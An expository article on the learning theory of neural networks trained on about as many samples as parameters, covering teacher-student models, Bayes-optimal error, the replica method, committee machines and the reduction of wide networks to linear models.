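# Neural Networks with as Many Samples as Parameters: An Open Problem in Learning Theory

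## The regime and the tools used to study it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function roughly reproduces a set of examples. Learning theory studies how well the trained network does on new inputs, and how this depends on the number of examples. The theory is fairly well developed at two extremes. When the hidden layers are extremely wide compared with the number of examples, the inner parameters barely change during training, and the network behaves like a simpler method with a fixed set of features. When there are far more examples than parameters, the data determine the parameters almost completely. When the two numbers are comparable, the network has enough data to learn its own features but too little to determine every parameter, and for decades nobody could calculate how well it does on new inputs.

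### Counting parameters and samples

The simplest deep architecture is the fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron. With one hidden layer it turns an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into a single output:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Each of the $k$ hidden units has a list $w_i$ of $d$ inner weights. The unit computes the weighted sum $w_i\cdot x$ and passes it through an activation function $\sigma$, a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU (which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero). The last layer's weights $v_i$, called readout weights, set how strongly each unit affects the output. The square roots only keep the numbers at a reasonable size as the network grows. A deeper network has more layers of hidden units, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

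Training uses $n$ samples, each an input $x$ with a label $y$. The training error is the average of $(y-f(x))^2$ over those samples, and the test error is the same average over new inputs from the same source. The usual training method is empirical risk minimisation, which searches for weights that make the training error small, normally with a penalty on large weights. The aim is to predict the test error, because a low training error does not guarantee a low test error.

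The network has $kd$ inner weights and $k$ readouts, so $d=200$ and $k=100$ give $20{,}100$ parameters. Theorists study the limit of ever larger networks because random fluctuations average out there and leave sharp formulas. They keep the width ratio $\gamma=k/d$ fixed, a condition called extensive width. The parameter count is then roughly $\gamma d^2$, so the number of samples $n$ must also grow as $d^2$ to keep pace. The second ratio is therefore $\alpha=n/d^2$, and there are about $\alpha/\gamma$ samples per parameter. For example, doubling $d$ to 400 and $k$ to 200 gives 80,200 parameters, about four times as many. At $\alpha=0.5$, the smaller network gets 20,000 samples and the larger one 80,000, almost exactly one per parameter in both cases.

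Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, call this scaling the interpolation regime. In it, $d$, $k$ and $n$ all grow without limit while $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed. The regime also covers deeper networks, since a weight matrix between two layers whose widths are proportional to $d$ has on the order of $d^2$ entries. Making $n$ proportional to $d$ instead gives far fewer samples per parameter. With two samples per input dimension, the example network would have 400 samples for its 20,100 parameters, or about fifty parameters per sample.

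### Exact fitting and double descent

The name "interpolation regime" is a little misleading, because in most of machine learning, to interpolate is to fit the training set exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, uses the word for zero training error. The interpolation regime is defined only by how three numbers grow together, so a network in it may have a sizeable training error, and a good one usually will if the labels contain noise.

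Whether an exact fit exists depends on the labels as well as on the numbers of samples and parameters. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a two-layer network can achieve an exact fit once $kd$ exceeds $n$ by a logarithmic factor. But if the labels follow, without noise, a rule that the network can represent, an exact fit exists for any $n$, because the weights that express the rule fit every sample. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the cases in between using a perceptron, a single layer of $d$ weights with a yes-or-no output. When all the labels are random, the perceptron can fit up to $n=2d$ of them. When only a fraction $\varepsilon$ are random and the rest follow a rule, the limit is higher, and it grows without bound (as $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$) as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to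 zero. The point where exact fitting stops can therefore be almost anywhere, depending on the labels, even when the theorist's choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ stays the same.

That point, the interpolation threshold, is also where test error peaks in double descent. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat et al., 2020) describes how, as a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. The same can happen as the training set grows, so more data can make a given model worse.

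Linear regression shows why test error peaks when the number of samples $n$ is close to the number of parameters $d$. With noise of variance $\Delta$ in the labels and $n\ge d$, the least-squares error above the noise is $\Delta\sum_i 1/s_i^2$, where the singular values $s_i$ of the data matrix measure how strongly the data constrain each direction in parameter space. Near $n=d$ the smallest singular value is almost zero, so the sum becomes very large. Nakkiran and colleagues plot the case $d=500$, $\Delta=0.25$ and a signal of variance 1. For Gaussian inputs, the expected error above the noise is then $0.25\times 500/(n-501)$, which is about 14 at $n=510$ and 0.25 at $n=1000$. At 510 samples the fitted model is much worse than one that always predicts zero. A penalty on the size of the weights removes the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that with the best penalty strength, which is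 125 here, the expected test error of this model never rises as samples are added.

Nonlinear networks have such a peak too, and its location explains how the names came to be confused. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) places it inside the interpolation regime, where the number of samples is of the same order as the total number of trainable parameters. For networks with $K$ outputs and a squared loss, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) corrects this location to about $K$ parameters per sample. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, class the threshold as a phase transition between underfitting and overfitting, marked by diverging variance.

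The peak at one sample per parameter is avoidable, because it comes from training with too little regularisation. The best possible method has no peak on average, since it could always ignore the extra samples. Most calculations in this field concern that method.

### The argument from language models

Barbier and colleagues point out that the regime matters in practice because large language models and diffusion models "do operate near interpolation". They cite a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, *Training compute-optimal large language models*, for the claim that the most efficient recipe for a fixed computing budget scales the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) in equal proportion. Typical sizes run from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. Language models also contain fully connected networks, alongside attention layers.

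This is suggestive but weak evidence. The compute-optimal rule is for choosing how large a model to train, and on how much text, within a compute budget. A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters does not by itself show how tightly the text constrains the weights. Tokens are also not samples in the theory's sense. The theory assumes independent inputs, each labelled with one number, whereas neighbouring tokens depend on each other and each requires a prediction over a whole vocabulary. The loss is different, but given the correction for $K$ outputs, it would be surprising if one token per parameter meant the same thing as one scalar label per parameter. Barbier and colleagues concede that language models are "far more intricate" than the networks they analyse, and only hope that some insights will carry over qualitatively.

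### Teacher and student

To determine exactly how much data a network needs, theorists must specify where the labels come from. Since the late 1980s they have used a second network, the teacher, to generate them. The teacher has the same architecture as the network under study, the student, and its weights are drawn at random from a known distribution, typically the standard Gaussian. The teacher turns random inputs into outputs, noise of variance $\Delta$ is added, and the student trains on the resulting pairs. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, trace this set-up to work by Gardner and Derrida in 1989 and by Sompolinsky and colleagues in 1990. In a rival setting, the storage problem, every label is a coin flip. Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*,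 uses it to study how many samples a network can memorise, but there is no meaningful test error because the labels follow no rule.

An obvious objection to these calculations is that real data do not come from random networks. Barbier and colleagues reply that neural networks can approximate very general functions, so learning a network is close to learning anything. This seems only partly right. Universal approximation concerns what some choice of weights can express, while the calculations average over random weights, which have none of the structure a real task would give them. *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) offers what is probably the better defence, that it is hard to imagine a plausible theory of deep learning that leaves even these simplified questions unanswered.

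What makes the setting so convenient is that Bayes' rule applies exactly. Suppose the learner has every fact about the teacher except its weights, that is, the architecture, the distribution the weights came from and the noise variance. Then the data $D$ turn that distribution $P(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$ into a posterior:

$$P(\theta\mid D)=\frac{1}{Z(D)}\,P(\theta)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\Delta}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_\mu-f_\theta(x_\mu))^2}{2\Delta}\right)$$

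Weights that reproduce the labels to within the noise get a high probability, and $Z(D)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the label of a new input, the optimal method averages the outputs of all possible students, weighting each by its posterior probability. Its test error is the Bayes-optimal error, and no algorithm can achieve a lower error from the same data.

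The bound ignores computing time, so there may be no practical algorithm that reaches it. It is also an average over teachers, so a method that happens to favour a particular teacher can beat it on that teacher. Finally, the optimal prediction is a posterior average of networks' predictions, not of their weights. Renumbering the hidden units together with their readouts leaves a network's function unchanged, so all numberings are equally probable under the posterior, and averaging the weights would give every hidden unit the same useless mean.

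Drawing one student from the posterior and using it alone costs exactly a factor of two. Fix a new input and write $t$ for the teacher's noiseless output, $g$ for the output of a single posterior sample and $m$ for the posterior average. Given the data, the teacher's weights are themselves distributed according to the posterior, because that is what a posterior is. So $t$ and $g$ are two independent draws from one distribution with mean $m$ and some variance $V$. The average prediction misses the teacher by $\mathbb{E}(m-t)^2=V$. The single sample misses it by

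$$\mathbb{E}(g-t)^2=\mathbb{E}(g-m)^2+\mathbb{E}(t-m)^2=2V.$$

In a toy case, the teacher's output is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ given the data. Predicting the average, 0, gives a squared error of 1. Guessing $+1$ or $-1$ at random gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to 2. Label noise adds $\Delta$ to both errors, so only the error above the noise doubles.

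Physicists call the exchange of teacher and posterior sample a Nishimori identity, and it holds only if the assumed distribution and noise are the true ones. Barbier and colleagues tested it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws samples from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle. They ran two independent simulations with $d=150$, $k=75$ and $\alpha=5$, or 112,500 training samples. After enough steps, the average squared gap between the two students' outputs matched the gap between a student and the teacher. They then halved the error of single samples to get the optimal error, which avoids much of the averaging.

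Maillard and colleagues found the same factor of two in ordinary training. For a noiseless teacher with a quadratic activation, gradient descent from a random start ended at about twice the Bayes-optimal error, and averaging its outputs over many random starts brought the error very close to the optimum. This is what one would expect if gradient descent picked at random among the weights that fit the data. They left a proof as an open problem.

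### Free entropy and the replica trick

The posterior for the example network is a distribution over 20,100 weights, and averaging over it by brute force is infeasible except in small simulations. Theorists instead work with its normalising constant $Z$. The average logarithm of $Z$ per sample, $f=\frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}\ln Z$, is the free entropy. With Gaussian noise, the information per sample that the data carry about the teacher's weights equals $-f-\frac12\ln(2\pi e\Delta)$. A formula for $f$ as a function of $\alpha$ therefore gives this information, and the same calculation also gives the test error.

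The logarithm is needed because $Z$ is a product of one random factor per sample, and the average of such a product can be far from its typical value. For example, if a hundred independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average of their product is exactly 1, but a typical product is about 0.0000006. A few very large outcomes raise the average. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the average of a sum is close to its typical value.

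Averaging a logarithm over random data is very hard, whereas averaging a whole-number power of $Z$ is manageable. The replica trick rests on an identity that connects the two:

$$\ln Z=\lim_{s\to 0}\frac{Z^{s}-1}{s}$$

For a whole number $s$, $Z^s$ is the normalising constant of $s$ copies of the student, all facing the same data. Malatesta carries out the calculation step by step for the perceptron. Given the data, the copies are independent of each other. Averaging over the data removes the data from the formula and ties the copies together, and the tie depends only on how similar they are. For copies $a$ and $b$ the measure of similarity is

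$$q_{ab}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^a w_i^b.$$

The integral over all the weights thus reduces to an integral over the numbers $q_{ab}$. The integrand is exponential in $d$, so for large $d$ only its maximum matters. One then assumes that every pair of copies has the same similarity $q$ (replica symmetry), obtains a formula that contains $s$ as an ordinary variable, and lets $s$ go to zero. For a perceptron whose weights have a fixed total length, this leaves one equation for $q$, which a computer solves by repeated substitution.

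Such a $q$ is an order parameter, one of a few numbers (or functions) that summarise a large system, as a magnet's overall magnetisation summarises its atoms. In the teacher and student setting, the teacher is interchangeable with a posterior sample, so $q$, the similarity between two students, also equals the similarity between a student and the teacher. This is called the overlap. With the usual normalisation, it is zero if the student has recovered nothing of the teacher's weights and one if it has recovered them all. At extensive width, the unknowns form a large matrix instead of a list, and the calculation also needs the HCIZ integral, which averages over all rotations of one large matrix relative to another.

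The last step is the weak one, because the derivation holds for whole numbers of copies and does not guarantee that the formula stays correct between one and zero. Cui and colleagues note that mathematicians have rigorously confirmed replica predictions in many cases, and that replica symmetry, an assumption that can fail in other problems, is always correct in Bayes-optimal ones. Maillard and colleagues still label their replica result a claim and sketch a separate route to a proof. A replica formula that matches simulations is very likely right, but it remains a conjecture until someone proves it by other means.

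### Splitting an activation into parts

One more tool separates what a network can learn cheaply from what it cannot. Any reasonable activation function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, $\mathrm{He}_1(x)=x$, $\mathrm{He}_2(x)=x^2-1$, $\mathrm{He}_3(x)=x^3-3x$ and so on, with Hermite coefficients $\mu_\ell$:

$$\sigma(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge 0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(x),\qquad \mu_\ell=\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)\,\sigma(z)],\quad z \text{ standard Gaussian}$$

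The polynomials are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs, so each part contributes $\mu_\ell^2/\ell!$ to the variance of the activation's output and the contributions simply add. The coefficients that Barbier and colleagues tabulate give these shares:

| Activation | Linear part | Quadratic part | All higher parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73.4% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| tanh(2x) | 83.8% | 0% | 16.2% |

If the readouts average to zero, the output of a wide random network splits in the same proportions. The network's linear part depends on only $d$ numbers, which are a particular combination of all its weights. The quadratic part depends on a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix. With $d=200$, that matrix has 20,100 distinct entries, which equals the parameter count only because $k$ is half of $d$. The cubic part corresponds to a three-dimensional array with about 1.35 million distinct entries.

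With 20,000 samples, the linear part is easy to learn, and in the limit the data determine it perfectly. The quadratic part has about as many unknowns as there are samples, so the student learns it gradually as $\alpha$ grows. The cubic and higher parts have too many unknowns to be learned separately, and they act like extra noise in the labels. However, all the parts come from the same $kd$ inner weights, so a student also learns the higher parts if its hidden units begin to align with individual teacher units (specialisation). This accounts for at most the last 3.3% of the variance for a ReLU teacher, but roughly a sixth for tanh.

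### Why the problem stayed open

Cui and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such questions were "widely open" even for a single hidden layer, and named the case of $n$ proportional to $d^2$ as a crucial challenge for the theory. A year later, Maillard and colleagues described the optimal error in this regime as an unsolved problem for one hidden layer, then solved it for the quadratic activation. Barbier and colleagues call the analysis of these networks "an open problem for decades" and a widely recognised challenge. They support the claim of wide recognition by citing the two earlier papers, which share two authors, so these assessments come from a small group of people who were working on the problem themselves.

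Barbier and colleagues list what a realistic theory should allow: a width proportional to the input dimension $d$, a broad choice of nonlinear activations, possibly several hidden layers, and as many samples as parameters up to a constant factor. Every earlier solvable model lacks at least one of these. Very wide networks keep their features frozen or need a special scaling of the readouts. Networks with linear activations can express only linear functions. Networks whose width and number of samples $n$ are both proportional to $d$ have too little data to get beyond a linear approximation of the teacher. The oldest simplification, which physicists worked out in the 1990s, keeps the nonlinearity and the ratio of samples to parameters but fixes the number of hidden units $k$ while $d$ grows. The parameter count $kd+k$ and the matching number of samples then grow only in proportion to $d$.

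## Networks with a few hidden units, and why their solution does not extend

The standard model with a fixed number of hidden units is the committee machine. It has one hidden layer whose readouts all equal one, and in its classic form every unit outputs only a sign:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]$$

The network's output is the majority value of its $k$ hidden units. Physicists could solve this model in the early 1990s because Elizabeth Gardner had already worked out how to analyze a single unit.

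### Gardner's volume

Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace this research back to John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory, in which $d$ connected neurons store patterns of activity. Hopfield's simple rule for setting the connections stores about $0.14d$ random patterns. In the late 1980s Gardner, partly with Bernard Derrida, asked how many patterns the best possible connections could store. Because the connections into each neuron can be chosen separately, the question reduces to a single unit with $d$ weights and $n$ random labels.

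Gardner measured the volume of all weight vectors that reproduce every label. Suppose the weights lie on a sphere. The first example rules out half of it, and each further example makes another cut through the centre. The remaining weights form an intersection of half-spheres, which, as Malatesta points out, is always a single convex piece. Its typical volume shrinks to zero at $n=2d$, which gives the perceptron's limit for random labels. If each weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$, the solutions run out at about $n=0.83d$, and getting from one solution to another may mean passing through weights that do not fit the data. The volume plays the same role as the posterior's normalising constant $Z$, so the same calculation gives the test error when a teacher provides the labels.

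*The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) rederived Gardner's result without replicas. It used Mézard's cavity method, which adds one element to a large system and calculates the rest of the system's effect on it. That effect is a sum of many weak, nearly independent contributions, so it is Gaussian and a few numbers describe it. Message-passing algorithms were developed partly from this work and also assume near independence.

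### From one unit to a committee

The easiest committee to analyze gives each hidden unit its own block of inputs, so the units are independent. Schwarze and Hertz found in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* (1992) that, for this architecture, the error of a network with continuous weights eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples per weight, much as it does for a single unit.

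Schwarze and Hertz's *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* analyses networks whose hidden units all receive the same inputs, with $k$ large but much smaller than $d$. When $n$ is proportional to $d$, every student unit ends up equally similar to every teacher unit, and the test error levels off above zero. Only when $n$ is proportional to $kd$ can each student unit align with its own teacher unit, which is called specialisation, and the error then drops suddenly. But the symmetric solution, with its higher error, remains metastable at any number of samples per weight, and the time a random training algorithm needs to escape it grows exponentially with the size of the network.

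Schwarze and Hertz also trained a small network by ordinary backpropagation, with 45 inputs, three hidden units and tanh in place of the sign functions. The average error over 50 runs levelled off and then fell smoothly. This average combined runs that had stuck in the symmetric solution with runs that had specialised, so it did not show the difference between them.

The summary that makes such calculations possible is a table. For a new Gaussian input, the student's output depends only on the $k$ sums $w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d$, and the teacher's output on $k$ sums of the same kind with weights $w_j^*$. All $2k$ sums are jointly Gaussian, and the correlation between student unit $i$ and teacher unit $j$ is their overlap

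$$q_{ij}=\frac{1}{d}\,w_i\cdot w_j^*.$$

The error therefore depends only on the $k\times k$ table $q$, however large $d$ is. Before specialisation, all entries of $q$ are equal, the student's units are interchangeable, and a committee does no better than a single unit could. After specialisation, the diagonal entries are larger than the others, once the student's units are renumbered to match the teacher's.

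### A proof, an algorithm and a gap

For 25 years these results rested on the replica method, and nobody had an algorithm that provably reached the predicted errors. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, supplied most of what was missing. Their formula for the free entropy, here per input instead of per sample, is

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\ln Z=\sup_{r}\,\inf_{q}\left\{\psi(r)+\frac nd\,\Psi(q)-\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq)\right\}$$

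where $r$ is a second $k\times k$ table. The formula replaces the problem of $kd$ weights with two problems that involve only $k$ numbers each. In the problem behind $\psi$, one estimates the $k$ weights attached to a single input coordinate after seeing them through Gaussian noise, with signal strength $r$. In the problem behind $\Psi$, one infers the $k$ hidden sums for a single sample from its label, when the overlaps $q$ say how much is already known about them. At the solution the two agree, so that an overlap of $q$ extracts a signal of strength $r$ from the data and a signal of that strength produces an overlap of $q$.

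The proof connects the real problem to the two small ones by a continuous path that gradually replaces the labels with direct noisy observations of the weights. It shows that the free entropy changes along this path by exactly the amount the formula requires. One step needs a positivity condition on how the overlaps respond to extra information. Aubin and colleagues stated the theorem without this condition in the conference version, but list it as an unproven assumption in the revised full version. The formula is therefore a theorem conditional on one technical assumption, which is much stronger than a replica prediction alone.

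Their algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), keeps a running estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. In every round it predicts the hidden sums for each sample, compares them with the label, and corrects the weight estimates, subtracting a term to avoid counting each sample's earlier influence twice. In the limit of large $d$, a simple recursion called state evolution gives the overlaps after each round by computing $r$ from $q$, then $q$ from $r$. Its stopping points are exactly the stationary points of the free entropy formula, so the same equations describe both what is possible and what AMP achieves. The two can differ because AMP starts with no information about the teacher and stops at whatever stable point it reaches, even if the formula has a better maximum elsewhere.

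Aubin and colleagues worked out three cases with noiseless labels:

| Teacher | Best possible method | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| $k=2$, Gaussian weights | specialises smoothly from $n\approx2.04d$ | the same |
| $k=2$, weights $\pm1$ | jumps to zero error at $n\approx1.54d$ | specialises at $1.58d$, reaches zero error at $1.99d$ |
| large $k$, Gaussian weights | jumps to a specialised solution at $n\approx7.65kd$ | stays at an error of 0.28 for any fixed number of samples per weight |

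With two hidden units and 10,000 inputs, AMP closely followed the predicted curves on ten random instances per setting. For binary weights, 17,000 samples would be enough to identify the teacher completely, but AMP would need about 19,900.

The gap at large $k$ is much wider. The specialised solution first appears at about 7.17 samples per weight and becomes the best one at 7.65. Beyond that, the optimal error falls roughly as 1.25 divided by the number of samples per weight. AMP gets no benefit until $n$ is at least of order $k^2d$, so the number of samples it needs per weight grows with $k$.

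The value of 0.28 has a simple origin. At large $k$ the table takes the form $q_{ij}=q_a/k$ off the diagonal and $q_d+q_a/k$ on it, and the chance that a student drawn from the posterior mislabels a new input is

$$\epsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos\left[\frac2\pi\left(q_a+\arcsin q_d\right)\right].$$

With many samples per input but no specialisation, $q_a=1$ and $q_d=0$. The student has then learned the sum of the teacher's weight vectors exactly, but nothing about how that sum divides among the units, and the formula gives an error of $\arccos(2/\pi)/\pi\approx0.28$. With full specialisation, $q_d=1$ and $q_a=0$, and the error is zero.

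The gap is a real limit on efficient learning only if no polynomial-time algorithm beats AMP in models of this kind, which is a conjecture. The simulations that got trapped in the 1990s are consistent with it but don't rule out better algorithms. The gap also looks smaller in easier settings. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, trained networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units on noiseless real-valued labels, which carry far more information than a sign. In this setting, the optimal error vanishes from one sample per weight onwards, while plain gradient descent specialised at about 2.3 samples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for the S-shaped error function. This delay is modest, but ten units may be too few to show what happens at large $k$.

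### Why the table stops being a summary

Everything above depends on the table being small. With $k=3$, the table has 9 entries, whether the network has 600 weights or 600 million. With $k=100$ and $d=200$, it has 10,000 entries and the network has 20,000 weights, so the table is no longer a compact summary.

The replica calculation breaks down when $k$ grows in proportion to $d$. The method keeps only the maximum of an exponential integrand, whose variables are now the table's entries, and each variable adds a small correction to the logarithm. For fixed $k$ there are about $k^2$ corrections and the exponent is of order $d$, so the corrections become negligible in the limit. At extensive width the exponent is of order $kd=\gamma d^2$ and there are $k^2=\gamma^2d^2$ variables, so the corrections are as large as the answer. AMP does not extend either, because each update requires integrals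 over $k$ dimensions, which Aubin and colleagues note already slow it down for $k$ above 2.

Letting $k$ go to infinity after $d$, as the large-$k$ results do, simplifies the table but does not reach extensive width. The hidden units become interchangeable enough that the table reduces to its two values, $q_d$ and $q_a$. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* made the same reduction in 1998. But when $d$ goes to infinity first, $k/d$ is zero and stays zero however large $k$ then becomes. Since $n$ is proportional to $kd$, the ratio $\alpha=n/d^2$ is zero too.

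This limit discards the differences among the overlaps between the teacher's weight vectors. Two independent random weight vectors have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.07 for $d=200$. Each overlap is negligible on its own, and the two-value table replaces them all with one common average. But there are $k(k-1)$ of them, and their squares add up to about $k^2/d$, compared with $k$ for the diagonal entries. The ratio is $k/d$. With 100 hidden units, it is one in ten thousand for a million inputs but one half for 200 inputs, and in the second case a table that ignores the individual overlaps describes a different network.

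Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared their optimal error with the result for extensive width. The two match if the activation has no quadratic part ($\mu_2=0$), and for any activation when there are very many samples per weight. With a quadratic part, they match at every number of samples only as $k/d$ goes to zero. Unlike a narrow student, a wide one can learn some of the teacher's quadratic part from few samples without specialising, as a kernel method would. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues therefore describe extending their equations to a width that grows with $d$ as heuristic, even if the width grows more slowly than $d$.

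The other natural attempt is to keep the width extensive and treat the unknowns as nearly independent, as the cavity method does. This fails for a reason that is easy to miss. If all readouts are equal, the quadratic part of the network depends on the matrix

$$S_{ab}=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_{ia}w_{ib},$$

where $w_{ia}$ is the weight from input $a$ to unit $i$. For Gaussian weights, any two different off-diagonal entries are uncorrelated, so it seems safe to treat them as independent. But three entries that form a triangle, $S_{ab}$, $S_{bc}$ and $S_{ca}$, have an average product of $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.1 in the example network. That is weak evidence about $S_{ab}$, but there are 198 choices of $c$. Adding up $S_{bc}S_{ca}$ over all of them gives a number whose correlation with $S_{ab}$ is about 0.8. The other entries nearly determine this one, and a method that looks only at pairs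 misses the connection entirely.

Several published calculations made mistakes of this kind. In *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021) showed how earlier attempts to factorise large matrices were inexact, and gave a systematic way to add the missing correlations as a series of corrections. Barbier and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier replica treatment of matrix denoising, the task of recovering a large matrix from a noisy copy. The HCIZ integral is an exact alternative, but only if every rotation of the matrix is equally probable. Gaussian weights with a quadratic activation meet that condition, but it fails under a general activation, where the individual hidden units matter.

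## Wide networks with samples proportional to the input dimension

One way to solve the problem at extensive width is to give the network much less data. Cui and colleagues let the input dimension, the width of every hidden layer and the number of samples grow in proportion, so $n/d$ stays fixed and $\alpha=n/d^2$ goes to zero. With $n/d=2$, the example network with $d=200$ and $k=100$ would train on 400 samples. The teacher can have any fixed number of hidden layers. Its weights, including the readouts, are Gaussian, and its activation is odd, like tanh. In this setting the replica method gives the optimal error in closed form, and the best possible student learns only a linear function.

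### Why the nonlinear part acts as noise

The replica calculation needs to know how similar the outputs of two posterior samples $a$ and $b$ are. For one hidden layer, the Hermite expansion gives the average product of their outputs on a new input:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[f^af^b]=\frac1k\sum_{i,j}v_i^av_j^b\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\left(\frac{w_i^a\cdot w_j^b}{d}\right)^{\ell}$$

Suppose no unit of one student aligns with any particular unit of the other. Each overlap in the brackets is then about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.07 for $d=200$. The linear terms can still add up to a sizeable total, because together they measure the overlap between the students' overall linear parts, each a list of $d$ numbers. The higher powers are tiny (0.07 squared is 0.005), and the random signs of the readouts make them cancel. When a student is compared with itself, however, the overlaps with $i=j$ equal one,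 so every power contributes fully. Each student therefore has a full-size nonlinear part that is unrelated to the teacher's or any other student's.

This is the Gaussian equivalence step. For the purpose of calculating the optimal error, a one-hidden-layer teacher can be replaced by a noisy linear one,

$$y=\sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\theta\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi,\qquad \rho=\mu_1^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\Delta+\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!},$$

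where $\theta$ is a list of $d$ Gaussian weights and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise for each sample. The real teacher is deterministic apart from its label noise, but the student cannot tell its nonlinear part from randomness. In a deeper teacher the same replacement works layer by layer. Each layer keeps a linear part and adds noise.

The step rests on two assumptions, both of which were conjectures in 2023. The first is that the outputs are Gaussian over random inputs. Mathematicians had proved this for one hidden layer with random weights. Learned weights are not obviously random, but by the Nishimori identity they have the same distribution as the teacher's. The second assumption is that no units align. Cui and colleagues inferred this from the committee machine, where specialisation needs a number of samples of order $kd$. At its large-$k$ threshold of 7.65 samples per weight, the example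 network would need about 153,000 samples instead of 400.

### Ridge regression is already optimal

Ridge regression fits a linear function by minimising $\sum_\mu (y_\mu-w\cdot x_\mu/\sqrt d)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$. If the labels really came from the noisy linear teacher, the posterior average would be exactly the ridge solution with $\lambda=\varepsilon/\rho$, the ratio of noise to signal. For uncorrelated inputs the optimal error $E$, label noise included, solves

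$$E=\varepsilon+\rho\,\frac{E}{E+\rho\,n/d}.$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the linear part that the student has not yet learned. (Cui and colleagues print the equation with an extra factor of one half. This is presumably a misprint, since it would leave half of the linear part unlearned however large $n/d$ became.) The widths of the hidden layers do not appear in the equation.

For noiseless labels and the activation tanh(2x), the formula gives these errors, as shares of the variance of the teacher's output:

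| Samples per input dimension | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 44% |
| 10 | 18% | 30% |
| no limit | 16% | 27% |

The last row is a lower bound for any method while $n$ is proportional to $d$. It is higher for the deeper teacher because each extra layer turns more of the output into effective noise.

Cui and colleagues tested this with $d=500$ and a nonlinear teacher with 700 units per hidden layer. The error of ridge regression on the teacher's data matched the predicted optimal curve for both one and two hidden layers. A student network with 1,500 units per layer, trained by gradient descent, did not achieve a lower error than the curve. They also sampled the posterior directly for a one-hidden-layer network with a shifted ReLU activation and $d=k=1000$, and the error agreed well with the formula.

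Linear methods are exactly optimal only for real-valued labels. If the teacher outputs only a sign, logistic regression comes within about $10^{-4}$ of the optimal error, and ridge regression on the signs comes within about $10^{-3}$.

### Counting unknowns

The number of unknowns in each part of the target explains the result. At $d=200$, 400 samples give two samples for each of the 200 unknowns in the linear part, but only one for every 50 unknowns in the quadratic part and one for every 3,400 in the cubic part. The student could instead try to find the weights themselves, but 400 samples are far too few for that too.

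Both routes become possible when $n$ is of order $d^2$. Cui and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using a noiseless teacher with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 620 parameters. They trained a student with 30 hidden units using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and compared it with well-tuned ridge and kernel regression. Once $n$ was comparable to $d^2$, the network's error was about $10^{-5}$. The kernel's error was roughly a thousand times larger, because it learned only a quadratic approximation of the teacher, and ridge regression had a larger error still.

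This experiment is good evidence that a network can learn the target almost perfectly when the number of samples is a modest multiple of its parameter count, and that fixed-feature methods can't. All the runs had $d=30$, so they can't show how the required number of samples grows with $d$. The claim that it grows as $d^2$ is based mainly on counting parameters.

### The proof

*Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier, 2023) proved a version of the equivalence for one hidden layer, but only when $n$ is much smaller than $k$. It left open whether the equivalence holds when the two are proportional. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues, 2025) settled the question for any fixed number of layers.

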